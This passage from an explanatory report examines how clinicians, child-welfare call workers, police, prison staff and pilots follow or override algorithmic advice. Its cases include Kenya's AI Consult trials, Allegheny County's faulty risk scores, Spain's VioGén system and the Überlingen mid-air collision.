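The colours were informative, but a clinician who left a red warning about a diagnosis in place was slightly more likely to be right than wrong, according to the graders. For laboratory tests and other investigations, the colours did not predict errors. The graders' judgments were uncertain. When two of them assessed the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was only modestly better than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

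### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors, and for history-taking, diagnosis and treatment the difference grew after the coaching began.

| Type of error | Relative reduction in the first month | Relative reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Investigations | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

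Korom and colleagues calculated that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the graders found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients gave an answer. Patients' behaviour after a visit was also a poor measure of their care. Patients who the graders thought had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for treatment than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they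 had got the medicine they wanted.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Penda found none in which the model's advice had caused harm. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, following the model's warnings would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these involved an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died. AI Consult had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen, but the case occurred in the early weeks, when warnings did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died, and the software had logged red warnings that the clinician could not see.

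OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who graded the visits. The authors all work for OpenAI or Penda, except for one from the Nairobi county government. The graders did not know which group each visit came from, which guards against some bias. The authors published their analysis code, but privacy rules prevented them from sharing the patient data. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) concludes that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. The benefit was larger from March onwards, with the same model, which partly supports this. But the graders found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended in green, so either the model missed many errors or the graders were too strict.

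### The later trial

A second trial began at Penda's clinics four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. Penda's Korom and Kiptinness were again among the authors. The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient had died or still had symptoms.

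Clinicians with the tool again had better notes, diagnoses and treatments, according to reviewers who did not know who had used it. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 serious warnings to be safe and appropriate. That is compatible with the first study's finding that fewer than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis contained a diagnostic error, because a warning can be appropriate even if the clinician checks and finds nothing wrong.

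The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure, and accounts of it disagree on the direction of the difference. Epocrates gives rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, while WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. Statistical adjustment can reverse a small raw difference, but neither figure shows that patients benefited.

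Bilal Mateen of PATH, a co-author, told WEMU that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. This trial enrolled one-fourteenth as many. Clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from colleagues who used the software. In the first study, one clinician said that users' better notes had influenced how colleagues without the software wrote theirs.

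## Child-abuse hotline workers who were shown wrong scores

A software fault at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a clearer test than the Kenyan warnings did. In Kenya, physicians had to judge afterwards which warnings deserved attention, and they often disagreed. Until February 2019, the hotline's software showed some miscalculated risk scores to staff who did not know about the fault, and researchers could later work out the correct scores.

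### A call, a score and a supervisor

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a call worker writes down the allegation, identifies the people in the household and looks them up in the county's records, which cover past child-welfare cases, criminal history and public services. The worker then recommends sending a social worker to investigate or closing the report. The law requires the county to investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but lets it decide whether to investigate many others, including most reports of neglect.

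The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to make better use of those records. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that call workers had previously investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. After the worker enters the details of the call, the tool returns a single score from 1 to 20. The first version estimated each child's risk of being reported again and risk of being placed outside the home, then showed the worker the highest score for either risk among all the children in the report.

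Most scores were only advisory, but a placement score of 18 or more for any child triggered a "mandatory screen-in". This was a kind of hard stop, since workers could still close the report with a supervisor's approval, which supervisors often gave. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that staff followed the flag 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. Social workers who investigated a family never saw the score.

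### The fault

The tool collected its data at the time of the call, and the database wrongly returned zero for some items. A family with several past reports could therefore appear to have none, and most of the wrong scores were too low. Most were also close to the correct score, so the errors were not obvious. The underlying records were accurate, and workers could still open them.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reran the model with the proper data to find the score each worker should have seen. That score was correct only in the sense that the model had worked as designed, so it could still be a poor guide to a particular child.

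The fault accidentally showed workers false scores about children, which no agency could ethically do on purpose. If workers simply followed the scores, they would investigate families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was right.

### What the workers did

They did not investigate them equally often. The table covers reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Score was too low | Score was correct or too high |
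|---|---|---|
| Workers sent the report for investigation | almost 60% | about 30% |
| Investigated families whom the county then accepted for services | more than half | 15% |

The second row suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. The social workers who made those decisions had visited the family and had not seen the score.

Workers also investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the reports whose correct scores were that low. They investigated about the same share of families who should have had a mandatory flag whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

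Workers who ignored the tool would have produced much the same pattern, because their decisions would have followed the facts in the records and not the faulty score. But the tool did influence which families the county investigated, though it did not fully determine the choice. After it was introduced, workers still investigated about 45% of reports, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for families who qualified for a flag and fell for families at low and moderate risk.

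### Scores that were too high

The evidence that workers could spot wrong scores is much weaker for scores that overstated the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of all reports shown with a mandatory flag and 57% of those where the flag was a mistake. They took the difference as a sign that workers could spot false flags.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer re-analysis also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, counted only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. With so few, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be chance. The re-analysis also found that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times higher for reports with a mistaken flag than for similar reports with no flag. When workers investigated wrongly flagged families, the county was less likely to offer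 those families services. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard of significance, but both point towards over-reliance.

Both comparisons may be right. Workers may have resisted a false flag more than a true one while still giving it more weight than it deserved. The rules could explain why workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. A worker who thought a score was too low could recommend an investigation without permission, but one who doubted a flag had to persuade a supervisor. Workers may also have feared missing an abused child more than visiting a family needlessly. The study cannot separate these explanations.

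### What the fault can and cannot show

The fault mostly affected families that had a history in the database, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a family's other data how far its score would be off. The errors were therefore not random, and families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that mattered to the workers.

The re-analysis suggests that workers did more than undo the errors in the scores. It compared reports that had the same correct score, allowing for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. The odds of an investigation were 70% higher where the displayed score had been too low than where it had been right. Workers who were only undoing the error would have treated the two groups alike. The families whose displayed scores were too low probably looked more worrying than even their correct scores implied, and the county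 accepted more of them for services.

The study therefore gives good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it doesn't show that they noticed anything wrong with it. A worker who saw four earlier reports in the file and heard a frightening story on the phone would recommend an investigation whether or not they suspected that the 12 on the screen should have been a 17.

The selective labels problem from the bail studies applies here too, because the county could offer services only to families it had investigated. Social workers may also have given weight to the same family history that persuaded the call worker, in which case their agreement is not fully independent.

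The overrides also made the racial gap in investigations smaller than the tool alone would have. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of the others. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%. That gap was no smaller than before the county introduced the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a later study that found a much narrower gap among the highest-risk reports after the tool's introduction.

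### Whether newer workers could do the same

De-Arteaga and colleagues pointed out that many of these workers had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. If that experience explained their success in overriding wrong scores, this safeguard would weaken as they left, which is the loss of practice Bainbridge warned about.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, divided 76 call workers into three groups. Eleven senior workers had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after, 16 junior workers had started later, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff. The three groups saw similar scores, and a similar share of each group's scores was wrong.

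Junior workers' decisions followed the displayed score more closely, while senior workers investigated more families at almost every score. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that senior workers were better at compensating for the fault. This is only mildly reassuring, because with 11 senior and 16 junior workers the study could have missed a difference. The junior workers had joined an office where experienced colleagues still handled about 40% of the reports, and an office where nobody had worked without a score might do worse. Cheng and Chouldechova also could not tell which group made better decisions, because they had no reliable record of which children came to harm.

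### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, measured harm to children using hospital records. Their randomised trial covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022 in a large Colorado county, whose screening tool came from the same research group as Allegheny's.

In this county, a team of about five social workers meets each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and it sends about 30% of them for investigation. For a random half of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 after hearing the allegation read aloud. The score estimated the chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. It was based mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The tool made no recommendation, and nobody had to use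 it. Still, the teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had about 13 hospital admissions with an injury per 100 children, compared with about 17 in the other group. This 21% reduction narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them, and none of the six was significant alone. The results are promising but not conclusive. One strength is that they come from hospital data that the agency did not produce, while most studies of these tools rely on the agency's own decisions.

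The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and families with high scores were no more likely to be investigated with the tool than without it. A study that measured only how often the teams agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Teams that saw the score chose different children at a given score. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm later than those turned down by teams that hadn't seen it, which suggests that the score helped teams recognise safer cases. Investigators also found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams hadn't seen the score. Meeting notes included slightly more references to siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's past, so they could focus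 more on the new allegation. They can't rule out that showing any number would have prompted the same discussion.

There were sensible reasons not to investigate some children with high scores. The law allows an investigation only if the allegation would amount to abuse or neglect, however troubled the family's past. In the previous year, the agency had also investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

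Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, the teams with access to the score did slightly better than it did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone is therefore stronger than its evidence on harm. The simulated rule would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without the tool. Still, the teams did at least as well as a rule based on a useful score, whereas most of the bail judges, who also had information the algorithm lacked, did worse than the rule they were compared with.

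### Conditions that made checking possible

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could disagree sensibly with the tool because they had heard the caller and could open the records it had misread. The fault made the scores wrong but left this evidence intact. If the county had replaced the records with the score, nobody could have caught the errors.

The workers also had far more time than a border guard or a bail judge gets. Cheng and Chouldechova report that handling a call and writing it up took 25 to 35 minutes. The score arrived after the worker had entered the facts of the case, so the worker could already have a view. In Colorado, too, the score arrived after the team had heard the allegation.

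Workers do not seem to have needed to understand the tool to decide when to rely on it. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they did not know which data the score used, and some reran the tool with slightly different details to find out. They decided when to rely on the score by working out from the allegation what was probably happening in the family. Some also said they felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether an explanation beside each score would have helped, because it might have exposed the false zeros but might also have persuaded workers not to open the records.

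The county had changed the rules by April 2024. If a household had a child under 16 and scored 18 to 20, the software showed a "high-risk" label instead of a number and selected an investigation by default. If every child was at least seven and the score was 12 or below, it selected no investigation. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. During the fault, workers could investigate a family whose score looked too low, and they corrected that kind of error best. If a similar fault happened now, a family with older children could be put in the low-risk group by mistake, and a supervisor would have to override the default before anyone visited.

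## When reviewers ignore advice and when they defer to it

Spanish police also use software that fills in an answer for a person to confirm, and according to the best-known account they hardly ever change it. VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry introduced in 2007, estimates the risk that a man reported for abusing his partner or former partner will abuse her again. Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that an officer interviews the woman and marks which of 35 risk factors are present, and the software uses a secret formula to turn the answers into a risk level. The level determines how closely the police protect her, from discreet occasional checks to a guard on her house.

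According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers keep the software's risk level 95% of the time. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, takes this to mean that officers see the level as more than a recommendation and have delegated their judgment to the system.

### One count from 2014

The 95% figure comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis by J. Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and the Australian broadcaster ABC News both repeat it, so these reports all rest on one measurement. Eticas also restates it as 95% of officers, which is a different claim because a few officers could have made most of the changes.

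No newer count seems to be public. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, the government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit. In 2019 the ministry added a second scale, for lethal violence, which can raise the risk level automatically. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción no 1/2025 de la SES* (2025) set up a new protocol called VioGén-2, and the official statistics for May 2026, *Sistema de Seguimiento Integral en los Casos de Violencia de Género* (2026), list four risk levels instead of the previous five. The 95% therefore describes how officers responded to a formula and a scale that the police no longer use.

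Even for its own time, the figure is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it looks. Under the rules Martínez Garay describes, officers can only raise a level, and only because of circumstances the form does not cover. If those rules already applied in 2014, an officer who thought the software had overstated the danger could not lower the level, and the case would have been counted as agreement.

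Officers also influence the risk level when they fill in the form. Two told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item requires judgment, such as whether a man is exaggeratedly jealous or whether he forced the woman to have sex. An officer who senses danger can mark more factors as present and get a higher level without overriding the algorithm.

There may also have been few risk levels to correct. Martínez Garay reworks a 2016 study of 407 cases, in which the software rated 211 women as facing no appreciable risk and three of them reported new abuse within three months. An officer who raised 5% of those levels would have raised about 11, more than three times as many as the three women who reported new abuse. Of the 196 women rated at some risk, 17 reported new abuse. Protecting all 196 makes sense if leaving a woman without protection she needs is more than about 10.5 times as bad as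 protecting one who doesn't need it. That condition seems easy to meet, since Martínez Garay notes that police protection barely affects the accused man's rights. New reports are an imperfect measure, because women don't report all abuse and police protection may have prevented some.

In 2018 a woman in Castellón reported her husband's threats, and VioGén rated the risk as low. Partly because of that rating, a judge refused her request to stop him seeing their two daughters. Seven months later the father killed both girls. The judge had received the software's estimate from the police, who had already approved it.

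AlgorithmWatch also cites a leaked document from the body that governs Spain's judges. Of 15 women killed in 2014 who had previously reported their attacker, 14 had a low or unspecified risk rating. But about 90% of the women in the 2016 study were rated as having no appreciable risk or a low risk. If that mix was typical, nearly 14 of the 15 would be expected to have such a rating even if the levels were unrelated to who would be killed. The levels therefore seem to have given officers little information about lethal danger. Closer checking might have helped only if officers could recognise that danger themselves, which is hard when, by the ministry's estimate, about one report in 10,000 is followed by a killing.

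### Risk scores in Catalan prisons

Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a system that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending. According to Euronews (2024), it scores each prisoner on 43 factors, such as mental health, and staff update the data after an interview every six months.

The evidence that staff defer to RisCanvi is weaker than the evidence for VioGén. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals' evaluations match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, and Eticas' *RisCanvi* reports that staff "seem to" accept its result by default, but neither gives a percentage. Staff may also agree with the score without deferring to it, because they reached the same view from the same interviews.

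Prison staff often had no current score to defer to. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports on 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. For 5,785 of them (79%), staff had either not yet carried out an assessment or had let it pass its six-month limit. The figure covers only prisoners involved in incidents, some of whom may have just arrived, so it doesn't give the share for all prisoners. But a prison can accept almost every score and still make many decisions without one, which a count of overrides would miss.

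### The cases side by side

The table compares these two systems with the earlier cases. It leaves out Colorado's child-protection scores, which came with no recommendation, and the trial of doctors using GPT-4, which did not count rejected advice. Few researchers have studied blame outside the bail courts, so the last column is based mostly on the rules and on interviews.

| Advice | When it arrives | How often people went against it | Whether they were right to, on average | Who bears the blame |
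|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alerts | After the doctor has chosen a drug | About 80% | Usually, by reviewers' criteria, but a minority carried much of the recorded harm | The doctor, whose override stays on record |
| Bail: advice to release | Before the judge decides | 54% in Kentucky; 70% for violent felonies in New York; 12% in the mid-Atlantic city | Probably not in the mid-Atlantic city; unsettled elsewhere | The judge, if the defendant offends |
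| Bail: advice against release | Before the judge decides | 4% for violent felonies in New York; 54% in the mid-Atlantic city; 48% in Dane County | Probably not in the mid-Atlantic city; probably yes in Dane County if needless cash bail counts heavily | The judge, if the defendant offends |
| Allegheny hotline: flags to investigate | After the worker hears the call | 39% | Unclear for false flags; workers did better at correcting scores that were too low | Probably the worker, above all for a missed child |
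| Forecasting experiments | Before the official forecasts | More than half the time, among people who had seen the model perform | No | Nobody |
| AI readings of chest X-rays | With the X-ray | No count; radiologists moved 18% of the way to the AI | Mixed, with no average gain from the advice | Nobody |
| Blood-clot software | Around the time of the reading | 30% at first, 12% by the second year | Unknown | The radiologist |
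| Red warnings in Kenya | During the visit, after the clinician records a step | 80% to 90% at first, about 60% later | Often not, especially for treatment | The clinician, whom the clinics ranked against colleagues |
| VioGén | After the interview | About 5%, in 2014 | Unknown | Unclear |
| RisCanvi | After the interview | Rarely; no percentage | Unknown | Unclear |

The third column does not measure how much people deferred, because it doesn't show what they would have done without advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes each response by the decision a person would make without advice and whether advice would change it. The paper assumes that a recommendation can push people towards the recommended action but never away from it. Under that assumption, a study with a comparison group can show how many decisions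 the advice brought into line with the recommendation.

Without the recommendation, Kentucky's judges would have refused lenient bail to about 69 of every 100 defendants for whom the law recommended it. The recommendation changed the decision for 15 of the 69, or 22%. In Dane County, the judge departed from 57% of strict recommendations without seeing them and 48% after seeing them, a 16% reduction in disagreements. In Kenya, the red warnings removed almost no disagreements at first and about half after the coaching. In Philadelphia, the nearly hard stop also removed about half of the orders that clinicians would otherwise have repeated. These effects are much smaller than the drift thesis suggests, though none of the four tools had been in use for long.

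Nobody records the level that an officer using VioGén would have chosen without the software, so the 95% agreement rate doesn't show how often the software changed officers' minds. If officers would have chosen the software's level for 90 of every 100 women anyway, it changed their minds about five women. If they would have chosen it for 50, it changed their minds about 45.

### Accuracy and private information

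Low positive predictive value explains much of how doctors respond to drug alerts, since few alerts call for action. But people can also ignore accurate advice. In Kenya, clinicians initially left most red warnings unresolved, although graders found a treatment error in most of the visits that ended with a red warning about treatment. In New York, judges refused release without conditions to most violent felony defendants with a perfect score.

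Whether reviewers have private information, meaning facts the algorithm lacks, predicts whether they are right to depart from its advice better than it predicts how often they depart. Hotline workers had such information and corrected many scores that were too low. Participants in the forecasting experiments had none but rejected the model anyway. Spanish officers have just interviewed the victim, an advantage few other reviewers in the table have, yet they seem to depart least. Most mid-Atlantic judges also had additional facts, but they used them badly.

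### Effort and timing

An explanation based on the effort of departing from advice fits more of the cases. A doctor can dismiss a drug alert with a click or two, whereas heeding it means choosing another drug and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. In VioGén, keeping the advice takes no work. To raise a level, an officer must identify something that the form missed, and a higher level brings protection measures that the police must carry out. In 2022, 2,839 officers were protecting about 73,000 women, or roughly 26 each. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less as their workload rises, which the extra work of raising a level would help to explain.

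A randomised trial in Philadelphia also supports the effort explanation, since clinicians were about four times as likely to drop an order when continuing with it was harder. The explanation fits Kentucky too, where judges could reject the recommendation with a few words over the phone. But in the forecasting experiments, choosing the model took no more work than choosing a human, so effort cannot be the whole explanation.

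Timing is hard to separate from effort. Once a doctor has chosen a drug, an alert creates extra work, whereas a risk level that appears before an officer has settled on one saves work. Bail judges receive their advice before deciding, and many reject it, so early advice doesn't guarantee agreement. A hospital could separate the two explanations by randomizing whether the same warning appears before or after the doctor picks a drug, and requiring the same number of clicks to dismiss it either way.

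Reviewers who see the advice before forming a view may also find the advice harder to check. The teams in Colorado heard the allegation before they looked up the score, and they seem to have used the score well. No trial has tested whether they would have done worse if they had seen the score first.

### Direction and blame

In the southeastern county that used the Public Safety Assessment and in the mid-Atlantic city, officials tended to accept advice to be lenient and reject advice to be strict. New York's figures for violent felonies might suggest the opposite.

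Judges tend to depart from advice that is far from their usual practice, and they depart in the direction of that practice. Kentucky's law recommended far more releases than judges had been granting, so most departures were stricter than the advice. In the southeastern county, the advice was much harsher than the judges' usual decisions, and most departures were towards release. People may therefore strongly resist a new recommendation simply because its designers chose a different cutoff from the one they would use.

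Unequal blame for mistaken releases and needless detentions fits the evidence from New York and Kentucky but is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Spain. An officer who leaves a woman's risk level low could face a scandal if her husband kills her, while few people would notice if an officer asked for too much protection. Fear of blame should therefore make officers raise levels often, but apparently they don't. Perhaps officers feel protected when they keep the computed level, while judges who release someone have to defend the decision as their own. Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for a VioGén level, which would make it easier for officers to blame the software. Officers may also keep the computed level because they have heavy caseloads or agree with it.

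Only an experiment could separate these explanations. For example, a police force could send half its reports to the courts as the named officer's assessment and half as the system's, with officers knowing which kind they were writing. If blame matters, officers should change the risk level more often when the assessment goes out under their name. They may also examine it more carefully, which researchers could test by following the women's later reports.

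### Expertise and mistakes already seen

People who think they know a subject well tend to follow advice less. The national security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than online volunteers did, and Allegheny's senior call workers followed the score less closely than junior ones. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same among customer service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Randomly chosen staff received an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which they could use, edit or ignore. Those with the best customer ratings beforehand used the drafts less and doubted them more.

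The weaker staff gained most from the assistant, and the best performers' ratings fell. Ni and colleagues don't think the best performers relied on it too much, since they followed its advice less than others did. They suspect it disrupted people handling several chats at once, because the best performers using it took longer to reply later in a conversation. If so, advice can slow and distract skilled workers without misleading them.

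Spain may be an exception to the pattern. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust its result. These officers have expertise in both the software and domestic violence, which could have opposite effects on how much they trust the tool.

Officers may also rarely see VioGén make a mistake. A woman it rates as safe usually reports nothing more, which seems to confirm the rating. When it rates a woman as in danger and nothing happens, the police can credit their own protection. Bail judges have a similarly one-sided view, since they learn only about mistaken releases. Doctors, by contrast, see irrelevant drug alerts all day. The idea that people ignore algorithms they have seen make mistakes therefore fits both doctors and the police. The forecasting experiments, which randomly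 assigned who saw the model's performance, support it. But people can stop paying attention to an algorithm that has made no mistakes.

### Reliance over time

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people online to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser whose advice was always appropriate. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves experts accepted the advice less often as the decisions went on, which Wolczynski and colleagues attribute to the accumulating effort of comparing it with their own opinions.

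For a random group of participants, the AI gave no advice on some randomly chosen decisions, so the remaining advice was no better than before. Withholding advice still slowed the decline among self-described experts, but people who thought they knew little tended to accept less advice. The participants were online volunteers who rated their own expertise, so the result may not apply to professionals who use a system for years. It does suggest that hospitals could get clinicians to pay somewhat more attention to alerts by showing fewer of them, even if the removed alerts were no worse than the rest.

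The drift thesis predicts that agreement will rise as reviewers stop checking. In practice, agreement has both risen and fallen. Judges in Kentucky and New York City became less likely to follow advice to release, while New York's clinicians mostly did not tire of new reminders. In Kenya, clinicians heeded more warnings after coaching, but some later slipped back.

Only the radiologists who used the blood-clot software moved towards agreement as the drift thesis predicts, and they may simply have learned when to trust it. The rejection rate alone cannot separate the two explanations, because they differ in which findings the radiologists still reject. Suppose the software flags 100 clots, 10 of them false, and radiologists at first reject 8 of the false ones and 22 of the true ones. By the second year they reject only 12 in total. If they have learned, the 12 might include 9 false clots,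 so one gets through. If they are checking less, the 12 might include only 3 false clots, so seven get through.

Answering this would take repeated tests with known mistakes. Every few months, a hospital could add archived scans with deliberately wrong findings to radiologists' training sessions and record how many errors each person catches. The Allegheny fault was an accidental version of this test, but it happened once, early in the tool's use, so it can't show whether workers would catch the same errors today.

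Rule changes can also shift decisions to the software, even if reviewers' habits stay the same. Kentucky's legislature attached a recommendation to a score that judges could already consult. Allegheny now selects an investigation by default for some families, and VioGén's 2019 scale can raise a risk level that an officer's answers would otherwise have left low. Because these changes were deliberate, courts and legislators can examine them more easily than a gradual loss of attention. The changes also make a high agreement rate harder to interpret, because reviewers can now agree by leaving a default in place, whereas earlier reviewers had to act.

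### Both mistakes in one person

The same person can trust a system too much in one case and too little in the next. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI gave its evidence too little weight, but they could still adjust their judgments too far because they treated it as independent of their own evidence. Allegheny's workers often corrected scores that were too low, but may have trusted mistaken flags too much. One judge Esthappan interviewed checked the reasons behind high scores but relied on the score when he had no time to read the file.

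RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool used in Catalonia's prisons, is fairly good at identifying prisoners who are unlikely to reoffend violently and much worse at identifying those who will. Martínez Garay therefore recommends using low scores to ease a prisoner's conditions without letting high scores automatically tighten them, but found that prosecutors tend to give great weight to medium and high scores, which are the ones most likely to be wrong.

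Designers can take such habits into account. McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied the rule that produced the recommendations. Participants did best with a rule that assumed people follow advice only when they are unsure. With it, they chose better than people without advice and better than the best algorithm alone. Rules that aimed only to recommend the best decision, as if people would always follow it, helped less. But the more successful rule would do little to protect a doctor who feels sure about a dangerous prescription.

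## Whether ignoring advice is itself a safety problem

Ignoring advice can be dangerous in three ways. People can miss true warnings, as when a doctor who feels sure about a dangerous prescription overrides the alert. An organisation can rely on a warning that staff ignore. Managers or legislators who see low compliance may make the advice binding, so that staff can't reject it even when it is wrong.

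Rejecting poor advice is the reviewer's job, and a reviewer who never disagreed would add nothing. Most of the overrides that Wong and colleagues examined in intensive care were appropriate, and Allegheny's call workers were right to investigate many families whose scores were wrongly low.

The reply is a good defence of the reviewer but not of the organisation. Staff may be right to dismiss most of a system's warnings, but if they dismiss nearly all of them, the organisation may be relying on protection it no longer has.

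### Safeguards that exist only on paper

Safety engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying how often a fault occurs by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a fault that could cause an explosion occurs at a plant once a year. A relief valve fails to contain it one time in 100, and the company assumes that operators will miss the alarm one time in 10. If the two safeguards fail independently, the company should expect an explosion about once in 1,000 years. If operators really miss nine alarms in 10, it should expect one about every 111 years.

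The company is unlikely to notice the difference, because the valve contains the fault 99 times in 100 whether or not anyone heeds the alarm. Even at the higher rate, it has about a 91% chance of going a decade without an explosion.

A safeguard that people often ignore can do harm if it replaces one that worked better. Suppose that a hospital's pharmacists catch 60 of every 100 dangerous orders. The hospital installs alerts, expects doctors to heed them for 80 of the 100, and stops the pharmacists' checks to save money. If doctors heed only 30, the number of dangerous orders that reach patients rises from 40 to 70.

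Human review can also appear to be a safeguard without providing much protection, as Green argued about government algorithms. A hospital may rely on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes while the doctors rely on the software to catch their own.

### How two aircraft avoid each other

A drug alert or bail recommendation concerns a single decision, but TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, advises two crews at once, and the right response for one crew depends on what the other does.

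The TCAS computer on each aircraft uses radio signals to track the distance and altitude of others nearby. If another aircraft gets too close, the computer first announces "traffic, traffic", which prompts the crew to look out and prepare. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The two aircraft's computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. They normally send the lower aircraft down and the higher one up, to keep the flight paths from crossing.

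The system does not fly the aircraft. A pilot has about five seconds to switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre, and should then reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both while guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, and he noticed the conflict too late. The table follows the timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

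| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend"; crew responds within about two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
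| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent, which the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had heard the instruction to climb. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed it out, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot mentioned it again eight seconds before the collision.

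The BFU concluded that the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The pilots had conflicting advice from a person and a machine, and they had already begun to do what the person said. This was not algorithm aversion of the kind Dietvorst found, since neither pilot had ever had to respond to a TCAS instruction in flight.

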